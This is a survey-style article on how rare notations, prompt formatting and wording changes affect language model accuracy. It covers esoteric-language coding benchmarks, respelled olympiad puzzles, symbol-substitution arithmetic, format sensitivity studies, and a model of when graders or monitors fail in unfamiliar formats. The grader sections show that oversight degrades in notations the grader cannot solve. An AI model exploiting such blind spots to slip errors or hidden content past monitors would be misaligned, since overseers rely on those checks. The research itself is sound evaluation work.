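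This contrast partly reflects how strict the languages are. Brainfuck ignores every character that is not a command, so a program is invalid only if it has an unmatched bracket. A low rate of invalid programs is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned Brainfuck's syntax. Sharma and Chopra write that the Whitespace interpreter ignores visible characters, but in their error analysis they write that it rejects any program containing one, so some of the failures behind the zero for Whitespace may come from the test. Either way, a sentence of English would break a Whitespace program, because the spaces between its words count as code.

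### What a workspace changed

In the workspace study, Sharma and colleagues used the same exercises in every language except Unlambda, whose interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through the 80 exercises in order in one long session and could keep anything it made to use in later exercises. It had three submissions per exercise, and after each submission it learned how many hidden tests its program had passed but not what the tests contained.

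| Agent | Whitespace (%) | Shakespeare (%) | Befunge-98 (%) | Brainfuck (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

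In two repeat sessions, no agent's total in any language varied by more than two exercises. The same six agents all score between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test in which agents fix reported bugs in well-known Python projects. Someone choosing an agent by those scores would not learn that one of them solves nearly every exercise in these languages and another solves about one in nine.

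GPT-5.4 and Opus did well in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 largely by not writing those languages directly. Opus wrote Brainfuck by hand for the first four exercises. Its program for the fourth, adding two integers, was 1,884 characters long and failed the hidden tests. Opus then wrote a generator, a Python program that outputs Brainfuck code, and the resulting 24,500-character program passed.

The generator names memory cells, tracks the current position and turns an instruction such as "copy this cell" into a string of Brainfuck commands. It stores a number as a sign and a row of decimal digits, so large totals fit. Opus reused this code in later exercises. When a generated program failed, an agent could fix the Python and regenerate it, which is far easier than finding one wrong symbol among thousands. The instructions had not suggested this approach.

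Sharma and colleagues tested how much the results depended on generators by making the two strongest agents write the rare languages directly. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 exercises to 29, and Opus from 64 to 27. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98. This restriction also took away the agents' command line, so part of the drop may come from losing its other uses, such as running scripts that try a program on many inputs. Writing the generators in Python specifically mattered less. With generators in JavaScript, GPT-5.4 solved 77 Brainfuck exercises and Opus 63, and with Rust they solved 79 and 55.

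The two studies together give four scores for GPT-5.4 in Brainfuck.

| Conditions | Exercises solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Description of the language only | 2 |
| Description and up to five revisions | 5 |
| Workspace, generators forbidden | 29 |
| Workspace, generators allowed | 79 |

The studies gave the model different instructions, so the size of each gain is approximate. Still, GPT-5.4 solved far more exercises with a workspace, even when it had to write every symbol itself, and it solved another 50 with generators.

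Weaker agents may have failed because they did not think of writing a generator or because they could not build one. To find out which, Sharma and colleagues gave three of them written advice drawn from Opus's work. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as decimal digits and test each program on varied inputs. In a further condition, the agents also received a small library of Python code. For Brainfuck, the library had ready-made parts for assigning memory cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, but no solutions to exercises.

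| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The numbers are exercises solved out of 80. Advice alone barely helped, so the main difficulty for Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini was turning an idea into working code, rather than finding the idea. Once they had working parts, they could build on them. The Brainfuck library included code for arithmetic and number printing, which many of the exercises need and which are some of the hardest parts to write. The rise in Befunge-98 is harder to explain, because the only code in that library was a simulator for running programs, and the agents already had an interpreter. Haiku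 gained little from either the advice or the libraries, and it stayed near the bottom whether it had three test runs per exercise or unlimited ones.

### Scarce data, hard languages or missing tools

A lack of tools explains much of GPT-5.4's trouble with these languages, but not all of it. Haiku and Kimi had the same tools and still solved only one Brainfuck exercise in twenty.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to scarce training data. They point out that models solve olympiad mathematics problems and write good code in languages less common than Python, such as Rust. So neither a hard problem nor a moderately rare language is enough to push scores close to zero. However, a language can make the solution to an easy exercise hard to express, and Sharma and Chopra describe the five languages as difficult by design. One of them solved most of the exercises using only the descriptions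 that the models received, but could also run each program and correct it. Sharma and Chopra did not measure how well human programmers do, with or without an interpreter.

The agents' scores fit the difficulty of the languages better than their rarity. Brainfuck is by far the most common of the four languages in the workspace study, but the six agents solved an average of 35% of its exercises, compared with about 48% in both Befunge-98 and Shakespeare and 84% in Whitespace. This is probably because the other three languages have commands for reading and printing whole numbers, while Brainfuck handles one character at a time. Rarity also doesn't neatly separate the two kinds of failure. Sharma and Chopra treat Whitespace as one of the rarest languages and Befunge-98 as a more common one, although they counted more Whitespace projects.

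Scarcity may still matter a lot. A model that had seen as much Brainfuck as Python might write it fluently without a generator. To separate the causes, Sharma and Chopra suggest inventing a small language and varying how much of it models see in training while keeping its difficulty fixed. Comparing the two existing studies cannot separate them, partly because the studies differ in more than tools. For example, Sharma and Chopra print, as a checked solution, a Shakespeare program with the line "You are 72.", which the instructions in the workspace study list as invalid.

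Both studies tested models from early 2026 or before, and developers have since released stronger ones. GPT-5.4 already scored close to the maximum on these exercises when it had a workspace, so testing newer models without one would be more informative. Sharma and Chopra planned to retest models on new exercises every six months, starting in November 2026.

### Puzzles in a disguised spelling

Translating an exercise into Brainfuck changes its difficulty as well as its notation. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang et al., 2026) comes closer to changing only the notation, by respelling puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical puzzle gives words or phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations. The solver works out the language's rules from these examples and uses them to translate something new.

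Swapping letters at random could destroy the pattern that a solver needs to find. In Turkish, for instance, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after e or i, *-suz* after o or u, *-süz* after ö or ü, and *-sız* after a or ı. The respelling therefore has to keep each pair of vowels together, although it can swap one pair for another. Khouja and colleagues wrote separate rules like this for each of 82 puzzles and produced up to six respelled versions of each. They didn't change people's names or any borrowed words that might help a solver. Two International Linguistics Olympiad medallists checked a sample of the respelled puzzles and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved them.

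Across the 15 models and settings, the highest score was about 59% on the original puzzles and 48% (GPT-5) on the respelled versions. More reasoning helped with the respelled puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% on them when it reasoned at length before answering and 30% when it did not.

Much of the difference comes from knowledge of the languages. In the original spelling, a model that knows some Welsh can translate into Welsh without working out any rules. When Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still answered 7% of hard-to-guess questions correctly in the original spelling, but only about 1% after respelling. Respelling also tended to lower scores most in widely spoken languages, by nearly 60 points on the Japanese, Finnish and Italian puzzles. Models had probably not just memorised the answers, because scores also fell on five puzzles from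 2025 that the organisers had not yet published online.

The gap in these puzzles therefore means something different from the gap in Brainfuck. Writing a program in Brainfuck adds work, whereas a model that knows Finnish can skip some of the reasoning when a puzzle is in ordinary Finnish. The respelled score is a better guide to how well the model infers rules, and the original score to how well it handles Finnish.

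People also find respelled puzzles a little harder. Khouja and colleagues randomly assigned 172 people to original or respelled versions of six fairly easy puzzles, and those given the respelled versions scored 5.7 points lower on average. On the same six puzzles, respelling lowered the models' average score by 8.6 points, but models trained to reason step by step lost only 5.8, about the same as people. The trial did not include the harder puzzles, on which even GPT-5 scored only 31%.

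Khouja and colleagues also calculated a stricter score from each model's worst result on any version of a question, which put GPT-5 at 29%. This figure overstates the effect of spelling, because the lowest of several results will usually be below the average even when the differences between them are random.

Khouja and colleagues tried to use language models to find mistakes in the reasoning that other models had written for these puzzles. The models missed real mistakes and flagged correct steps, so the researchers read some of the reasoning themselves. This failure is directly relevant to monitoring, but we can't attribute it to notation alone, because the puzzles are difficult in any spelling.

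### Sums written in words

A rare notation may be hard because its symbols are unfamiliar, or because they already mean something else. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities. They replaced the ten digits, the plus sign and the equals sign with new symbols, gave the model a table of their meanings, and asked it to add two numbers of three to five digits.

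In the hardest version, the symbols were words that together formed a question. One table used "what" for 3, "is" for 4, "the" for 8, "capital" for 2, "of" for 5 and "France" for the plus sign, with other words for the remaining symbols. The sum 34825 + 6071 then became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The correct reply is 40896, in digits or in the new symbols, but an easy mistake is to answer "Paris".

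De Leeuw and colleagues used the same five sums with every kind of symbol and ran each prompt ten times. The table shows how often four models, all from 2024 or early 2025, gave the correct total.

| What the symbols were | GPT-4o (%) | o1 (%) | DeepSeek V3 (%) | DeepSeek R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings of letters | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Unrelated words | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
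| Words forming a statement | 82 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Words forming a request for a long answer | 60 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| Words forming a question with a one-word answer | 40 | 94 | 88 | 40 |

Meaningless symbols did little harm, so unfamiliar notation may not be a serious obstacle when the task is easy and the model has a key. Familiar words with a competing meaning did much more harm, at least to GPT-4o and R1. GPT-4o always attempted the sum instead of answering the question, but it still got most of the totals wrong in the hardest version. An overseer could make a similar mistake when it reads a text that uses ordinary words in a special sense, and its reply would not show that the wording had caused the error.

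The results for R1 may be unreliable, because they are identical to GPT-4o's in four of the five rows and De Leeuw and colleagues do not explain why. The hardest version also mixes two difficulties. A phrase such as "answer in one word" is itself an instruction, so a model that obeys it may be resolving a conflict between instructions rather than failing to handle symbols.

De Leeuw and colleagues' data give little support to their conclusion that language models lack genuine reasoning, or to their suggestion that training models to reason step by step may make them easier to mislead. The reasoning model o1 was correct in every run with four of the five kinds of symbol, and it did far better than GPT-4o, which comes from the same company. Another reasoning model, R1, did worse than V3, but the models in each pair differ in more than their reasoning training.

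### How tokenization can make a notation harder to read

A common way to build a tokenizer is to start with single characters and repeatedly join the pair that appears most often in a large sample of text. Frequent words and endings become single tokens, while rare strings stay split into several.

An unusual notation can therefore take up more tokens, which gives the model more pieces to combine, and those pieces may not match the units that matter for the task. In ordinary Turkish spelling, a common ending may be a single token, but after respelling its letters may be split up or joined to the end of the word before it. In Brainfuck, a run of ten plus signs may become two or three tokens of different lengths, and the model has to know those lengths to count the signs.

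Khouja and colleagues tested whether tokenization explained the effect of respelling. They forced Aya-23-35B, an open multilingual model, to read the puzzles one character at a time. With normal tokenization, it scored 8.7% on the original puzzles and 5.0% on the respelled ones. With every character as a separate token, it scored 5.3% and 3.5%. With dashes between the letters, it scored 5.1% and 4.5%. Both methods narrowed the gap only because scores fell more on the original puzzles than on the respelled ones. This is some evidence against tokenization as the main cause. But Aya's scores were very low to begin with, and text split into single characters is itself unfamiliar to the model.

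Sharma and Chopra checked whether tokenization explained the score of zero in Whitespace. They found that current tokenizers have separate tokens for spaces, tabs and line breaks, and that a correct program passes through them unchanged, so the models could output valid Whitespace. The models may still have had trouble keeping track of long strings of invisible characters. In the workspace study, Opus avoided this difficulty by writing a generator with named commands before attempting the first Whitespace exercise.

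The effects of tokenization are also hard to separate from those of rarity, because tokenizers split a notation into more pieces when it is rare in the text used to build them. The experiments by Reddy and colleagues with numbers in different scripts come closest to separating the two, because their analysis controlled for the script.

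## Small changes of wording and layout, and how much is the fault of the test

Replacing a colon with a space does not give a model extra work the way writing a program in Brainfuck does, but several studies have found that changes this small can move a model's score by tens of percentage points. Later work traced much of this movement to the way tests score answers and some of it to questions that were less clear than their writers thought, though these two causes do not explain all of it.

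### Spaces, colons and capital letters

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the fixed parts of a prompt. These include the capitals in labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the characters after each label, the spacing between fields and the way the prompt numbers its options. They treated two formats as equivalent if both had the same labels in the same order. The spread for a task is the gap between the best and worst equivalent formats,

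$$\max_i a_i - \min_i a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the model's accuracy with format $i$. If three formats give 55%, 62% and 70%, the spread is 15 points.

Sclar and colleagues tested ten random formats on each of 53 tasks and found a median spread of 7.5 points between the best and worst formats. The largest spread was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats per task, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The spread depends on how many formats the experimenter tries, because adding formats can only widen the gap or leave it unchanged. They estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least 5 points to the spread for about 17% of tasks.

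Running every format on every question would take a lot of compute. The tool FormatSpread instead tries formats on small batches of questions and runs more tests on those that look likely to be the best, then does the same for the worst. In one setting, its estimate came within 2 points of the true spread between the best and worst formats after running only 5% of the possible tests.

No format was best for every model. A format that beat another on one model also beat it on a second model in only 56–61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. A benchmark that uses a single format can therefore favour one model by luck. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it lost by at least 2 points in a different format.

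The size of the effect also depended on the scoring method. In the main results, the model's answer was the valid option to which it gave the highest probability. When Sclar and colleagues instead checked whether the model's written reply began with the right answer, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Many replies matched no valid option, and for the Falcon models, accuracy was almost perfectly correlated with how often the reply matched any option, right or wrong.

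Two examples suggest that the scoring method can change which format looks better. The task was to classify a passage by the type of stereotype in it. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% when the score came from option probabilities. In the matching example with written replies, removing them lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 33.2%. The model is not named in the published examples, so a difference between models could also explain the reversal.

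Newer models can be just as sensitive to a single character. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 punctuation marks and symbols as the separator between worked examples in a prompt. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the gap between the best and worst separators was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?".

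The gap for GPT-4o is again an extreme figure. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% across the 30 characters, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Without the question mark, which accounts for more than half of the variance, the standard deviation would be under 6 points. Larger models were not reliably steadier. On a set of common-sense questions, the gap was 40 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 29.1 points for the 8B version.

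Telling the model which character separated the examples made scores steadier and raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14.2 points. This suggests the model had sometimes failed to tell where one example ended and the next began, which is a reading error rather than a scoring error.

### How much comes from the scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) scored seven models in two ways to separate wrong answers from scoring errors, using 12 versions of the prompt for each of six benchmarks. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compared the probabilities a model gave to the options, without using its written reply. This method can score answers wrongly when the prompt asks for a particular sentence, as in one version that requested "I have chosen option" followed by the choice. In the other method, Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the replies using the reference answers.

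On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the conventional method ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the grader, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also report a range of 17 points for the grader's scores, which is impossible with such a small deviation. It is probably a misprint for 1.7.) The ranking of the four open models was also more stable with the grader. The average correlation between rankings from different prompts, which is 1 when the order never changes, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

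The improvement was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. Fixed rules did not always lower the correlation. On competition mathematics, the conventional method simplified algebraic expressions before comparing them, and the correlation was 0.96 with either method.

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their human check supports this for average scores but less so for individual answers. Three annotators marked one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked using all 12 prompts. The model was right with some prompts and wrong with others on 27% of the questions overall, and on 48% of those from GPQA Diamond. An average can stay level because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. A stable average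 may be good enough for comparing models on a benchmark, but a grader or monitor has to judge individual answers or actions correctly.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often a scoring program could find any answer in a model's reply. Four models answered questions from seven benchmarks in five layouts, giving 140,000 replies. The layouts included a bare answer, labelled lines and JSON, a data format that programs use to exchange information. The index is the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst layouts.

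| Model | Gap in accuracy (points) | Gap in share of replies with a readable answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

When the prompt asked for JSON without any extra formatting, Phi-4 still began 85.3% of its replies with the marks that open a block of code. The scoring program found an answer in only 2.8% of replies, so Phi-4's recorded accuracy was low, at 0.7%. Across all combinations of model, benchmark and layout, accuracy and the share of replies the program could read had a correlation of 0.825.

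Part of that correlation comes from the scoring, because the program counted every unreadable reply as wrong. Mehta also limited replies to 24 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning in the layout that called for it. But readability does not explain all the differences in accuracy, since some layouts raised accuracy even when the program could already read nearly all the replies.

Phi-4's code marks are a serious failure only if the next program in a chain accepts only bare JSON. Otherwise, a few lines of code could remove them. Developers can often prevent them by restricting the model's output to valid JSON during generation. This fixes the layout, but it doesn't show whether the answer is correct or stop answer checkers from rejecting correct answers.

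### Adding an irrelevant clause

Better scoring cannot help if a change alters the question itself. Whether the changes did this became the main dispute over *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a widely cited study from Apple. The researchers took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. They concluded that current models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

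Part of Mirzadeh and colleagues' evidence was that scores varied between versions of the same problems. Gemma2-9B's accuracy differed by more than 12 percentage points between its best and worst sets of 100 problems. Changing the numbers affected models more than changing the names. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, perhaps because the originals had leaked into their training data, but GPT-4o hardly changed, scoring 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drop from the originals is not significant under some critics' statistical assumptions.

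Adding a clause that seemed relevant but was not supposed to affect the answer lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | New names and numbers (%) | With an added clause (%) |
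|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-9B | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |

These figures measure faulty reasoning only if the clause is irrelevant. In one problem, someone buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. The intended reading is more literal, but a reader could reasonably assume the questioner mentioned the donation for a reason.

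Other mistakes are harder to blame on the test. In one problem, the task is to work out what a shopper should pay now. Prices were 10% lower last year, which doesn't affect the answer of $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

A rerun in March 2026 tested how much of the drop came from ambiguity. Apple had not released the problems with added clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 1,000 problems, of which 945 were usable. Without filtering, accuracy fell by almost as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the clauses and classed only 117 of the 945 as irrelevant. It kept one about some of the boys in a problem being siblings of some of the girls. It left out one in which officials had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, because that could well change his total.

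On the 117 remaining problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0 to 2 points lower with the added clauses than without them, and none of these differences was statistically significant. GPT-4o's result matters most because the rerun used the version that was current when Mirzadeh and colleagues published their study. Improvements in newer models therefore cannot explain why its drop disappeared on the filtered problems.

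The rerun used only 117 problems, so it could easily have missed a real drop of three or four points. Claude Opus 4.6 also reviewed the clauses and kept 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. The two reviewers agreed poorly, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either selection. The new clauses may also differ from Apple's.

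Because the reviewers were language models, the filter may also have removed fair but difficult problems along with ambiguous ones. A clause that GPT-5.5 easily recognises as irrelevant may also be easy for the models under test. Human reviewers could help settle whether it did. For now, the rerun shows that the 2024 figures don't measure failed reasoning alone, but it doesn't show that ambiguity explains the whole drop.

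Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked for the source of the errors inside Llama-3.3-70B. They also had to rebuild the problems, and they added a control set with neutral descriptions that matched the irrelevant clauses in length and numbers. By copying internal activity from one problem to another, they identified the layers where the model determines which operations to perform, before it fills in the numbers. The irrelevant clause disrupted this planning stage. Strengthening a small group of components that counteracted the wrong plan corrected 51% of the failures.

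This evidence suggests that the model can usually do the arithmetic but plans a different calculation from the one the test expects. That fits both sides of the dispute, because a model that reasonably treated an ambiguous clause as relevant would also plan a different calculation. Locating the change inside the network therefore does not show that it was a mistake.

### Errors that better tests do not remove

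*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a short family puzzle: if Alice has three brothers and six sisters, how many sisters does each brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is also their sister. Only the numbers change between versions, and they never exceed seven, so every version needs the same reasoning and is about equally hard.

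An early version of GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another, in 60 attempts at each. The pattern was similar whether the prompt encouraged careful thinking or asked for only the final number. Models trained to reason step by step, including o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on average, but their accuracy still varied widely across versions of this puzzle and of similar ones.

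Faulty scoring is an unlikely explanation, because the models gave their answers in the requested form, which a program could easily extract. Ambiguity isn't the explanation either, because the possibility that Alice has half-siblings doesn't depend on the numbers in the puzzle. The models also did consistently well on simpler questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total. That question has the same answer as the puzzle, so the models could read the text and add one when the question pointed more directly to the sum.

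This is good evidence that a model's success can depend on details that should not matter, but it comes from a narrow group of puzzles. The reasoning models named above date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. Training on the puzzles can also hide the weakness. Llama 3.1 8B went from near zero to strong performance after Nezhurina and colleagues trained it on examples, so a high score on a published puzzle is weak evidence that the model would solve a new one.

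If unfamiliar wording causes errors, rewriting the problems in familiar wording should fix some of them. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer tested this in *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) with five small open models and four sets of arithmetic word problems. For each problem that a model got wrong, they found the most grammatically similar problem that it had solved. A language model then rewrote the failed problem to match the solved problem's grammatical structure, and the original model tried again.

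Accuracy rose in every case, by 0.5 to 15.5 points. On GSM8K, LLaMA-8B went from 75.4% to 83.3% and Qwen-7B from 84.5% to 88.9%. Across the five models, rewriting fixed 13% to 32% of the GSM8K failures.

These gains probably overstate the effect of grammar. Only failed problems got a second attempt, so the totals could only rise. A fairer test would also rewrite the problems the model had solved and count how many it then got wrong. The rewritten problem could also include part of the solution. One problem began with a long description of Luke building sandcastles at the beach, and the new version began with the number of levels and how their sizes were related.

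Williamson and colleagues also found that the GSM8K problems that models failed were grammatically more complex. But their measure of complexity includes the number of content words, so it partly reflects length. Longer problems often need more steps, which could cause errors regardless of grammar.

### Training on several formats at once

Developers can also try to make the models themselves less sensitive to format. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (June 2026), Liu, Zheng and colleagues rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. Each question had three wordings in every format, and a model counted as solving a question in a given format if it got at least two of the three right. No question appeared in both the training and test sets.

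The table shows results for GLM4-9B, an open model. The last column is the share of questions solved in all four formats among those solved in at least one.

| Training | Solved in at least one format (%) | Solved in all four (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.7 | 12.1 | 15.8 |
| Every question in four formats | 92.2 | 19.6 | 21.3 |
| 30% of questions in four formats, the rest multiple-choice | 90.2 | 17.8 | 19.7 |
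| Multiple-choice only | 81.6 | 12.1 | 14.8 |

The last two rows used the same number of training examples, so the difference between them comes from the variety of formats, not extra practice. The 30% were the questions on which the untrained model had been least consistent. Training on them alone gave about three quarters of the gain in questions solved in all four formats. A random 30% did slightly worse for GLM4-9B and slightly better for Llama-3.1-8B.

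Even after full training, GLM4-9B solved only about a fifth of the questions in all four formats. Format explains only part of that low figure, because recalling an answer is harder than recognising it in a list. Guessing also lowers the consistency score by inflating the number of questions that count as solvable. A model that guessed at random on true-or-false and four-option questions would get about 58% of questions right in at least one of those two formats.

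Guessing affects scores less in the hardest format, fill-in-the-blank. Before training, GLM4-9B solved 24.8% of the questions in that format, and it also solved about half of those same questions in the other three formats. After full training, it solved 32.5% in the fill-in-the-blank format, and about 60% of those in the other three as well. So the training improved both the model's knowledge of the answers and its consistency across formats.

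Larger models started out more consistent. Without further training, the 32B version of GLM4 solved 26.0% of questions in all four formats, more than the 9B version solved after training. Training raised the 32B version's score to 31.1%. The benefits of training carried over only weakly to BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, where full training raised GLM4-9B's accuracy by 1.2 points on open questions, 0.9 on multiple-choice and 0.1 on true-or-false.

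*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found that training on many wordings of the same instruction raised average accuracy but did not reliably make answers to individual examples more stable. No wording was best for every example. On average, 54% of the variability for individual examples came from how the wording interacted with the example.

Part of the difficulty arises during training, because different wordings of one task can call for opposite adjustments. For 57% of the trainable parameters, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions, and ordinary averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total adjustment. Sadrieh developed two methods that resolve these conflicts before combining the adjustments. When all of a model's parameters were trainable, the methods nearly halved the variability for individual examples, with little loss of accuracy.

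## Whether a grader can judge what it cannot solve

*Competence, Not Accuracy* models a grader with no reference answer as a second solver, which works out its own answer and accepts the one under review if the two match. If graders do work this way, a grader that cannot solve problems in an unfamiliar format cannot reliably grade them either.

### A grader as a second solver

The model applies to questions with one right answer among $k$ possible answers, such as four-option multiple choice. It assumes that the grader reaches its own answer independently of the one it is grading, and is right with probability $c$. It also assumes that when the grader is wrong, it is equally likely to choose any of the $k-1$ wrong answers, and that the grader gives a score of 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ.

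AUC measures how well these scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that the grader scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

A right answer scores 1 with probability $c$. A wrong answer scores 1 when the grader has made the same mistake, and the probability of this is the shared error rate, $r$. The right answer therefore beats the wrong one with probability $c(1-r)$, and the two tie with probability $cr + (1-c)(1-r)$. Counting ties as half gives

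$$\text{AUC} = c(1-r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[cr + (1-c)(1-r)\right] = \frac{1 + c - r}{2}.$$

If the grader's mistakes are spread evenly, it matches a particular wrong answer with probability $r = (1-c)/(k-1)$. Substituting this gives

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{ck - 1}{2(k-1)}.$$

The grader does better than chance only if $c$ is greater than $1/k$, the accuracy of random guessing. When answers are free text, $k$ is very large and two independent mistakes almost never match, so the AUC approaches $(1+c)/2$. The false rejection rate is $1 - c$ and the false acceptance rate is $r$, so $c - r$ is also the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers.

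The formula with $k$ is best read as an upper limit on the AUC. Random noise in the scores pulls the AUC towards 0.5. If the grader tends to make the same mistakes as the model it grades, $r$ is higher than the even spread implies, and the AUC is lower. Once $r$ exceeds $c$, the grader tends to score wrong answers above correct ones, even if it solves more questions than it would by guessing.

### How a good average can hide a weak format

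Suppose a grader solves 90% of four-option questions in a familiar format and 40% in an unfamiliar one. These invented numbers illustrate what the model implies.

| Format | $c$ | $r$ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Unfamiliar, mistakes spread evenly | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Unfamiliar, mistakes often shared | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

If 95% of the comparisons between right and wrong answers come from the familiar format, the average AUC is 0.92 when mistakes are evenly spread and 0.91 when they are shared. Neither figure would worry a developer, but with shared mistakes, the unfamiliar format would contribute only 5% of the wrong answers but about 44% of the false acceptances.

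These averages compare answers to the same question. Comparing answers across questions can make a grader look better than it is. Suppose a model gets an easy question right 90% of the time and a hard one right 10% of the time. A grader that scores every answer to the easy question high and every answer to the hard one low would have an overall AUC of 0.90 without reading any answers, but an AUC of 0.5 within each question. Format could have the same effect. If models fail more often in a rare notation, a grader that marks down everything in that notation will seem good at spotting errors.

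### Where discrimination fell to chance

*Competence, Not Accuracy* tested the model during runs of a program that repeatedly revises written instructions for Claude Haiku. The program kept a revision only if an automatic check showed that Haiku's answers had improved. A grader scored the same answers, but its scores did not affect which revisions the program kept. Each grader also answered the questions itself, which gave an estimate of $c$. Unfinished attempts counted as failures.

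| Task | Grader | $k$ | $c$ | Predicted ceiling | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Claude Sonnet | 5 | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions | Claude Sonnet | Free text | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual questions | Claude Haiku | Free text | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| Graduate science | Claude Sonnet | 4 | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| Graduate science | Claude Haiku | 4 | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 |

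In mathematics, where Sonnet solved only slightly more questions than it would have by guessing, its scores carried no useful information. The measured AUC was below the ceiling in every row except the last. The two science rows compare answers across questions, which can inflate the AUC. On the factual questions, comparing across questions raised Sonnet's AUC from 0.735 to 0.855. Haiku may also solve more questions when it can read someone else's reasoning, which would put its true ceiling above 0.694.

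Four graders from other developers also did poorly in mathematics, solving 8–21% of the questions, with AUCs from 0.31 to 0.57. The paper calls these AUCs near-random, but two of them, 0.31 and 0.32, are well below chance. For Qwen-7B, one of those two graders, the formula would require a shared error rate of about 0.57, compared with 0.20 if its mistakes were spread evenly. These figures compare answers across questions, so differences in difficulty may have distorted them. On the science questions, two graders solved 37% and 42%, clearly above the guessing rate of 25%, but still had AUCs just below 0.5.

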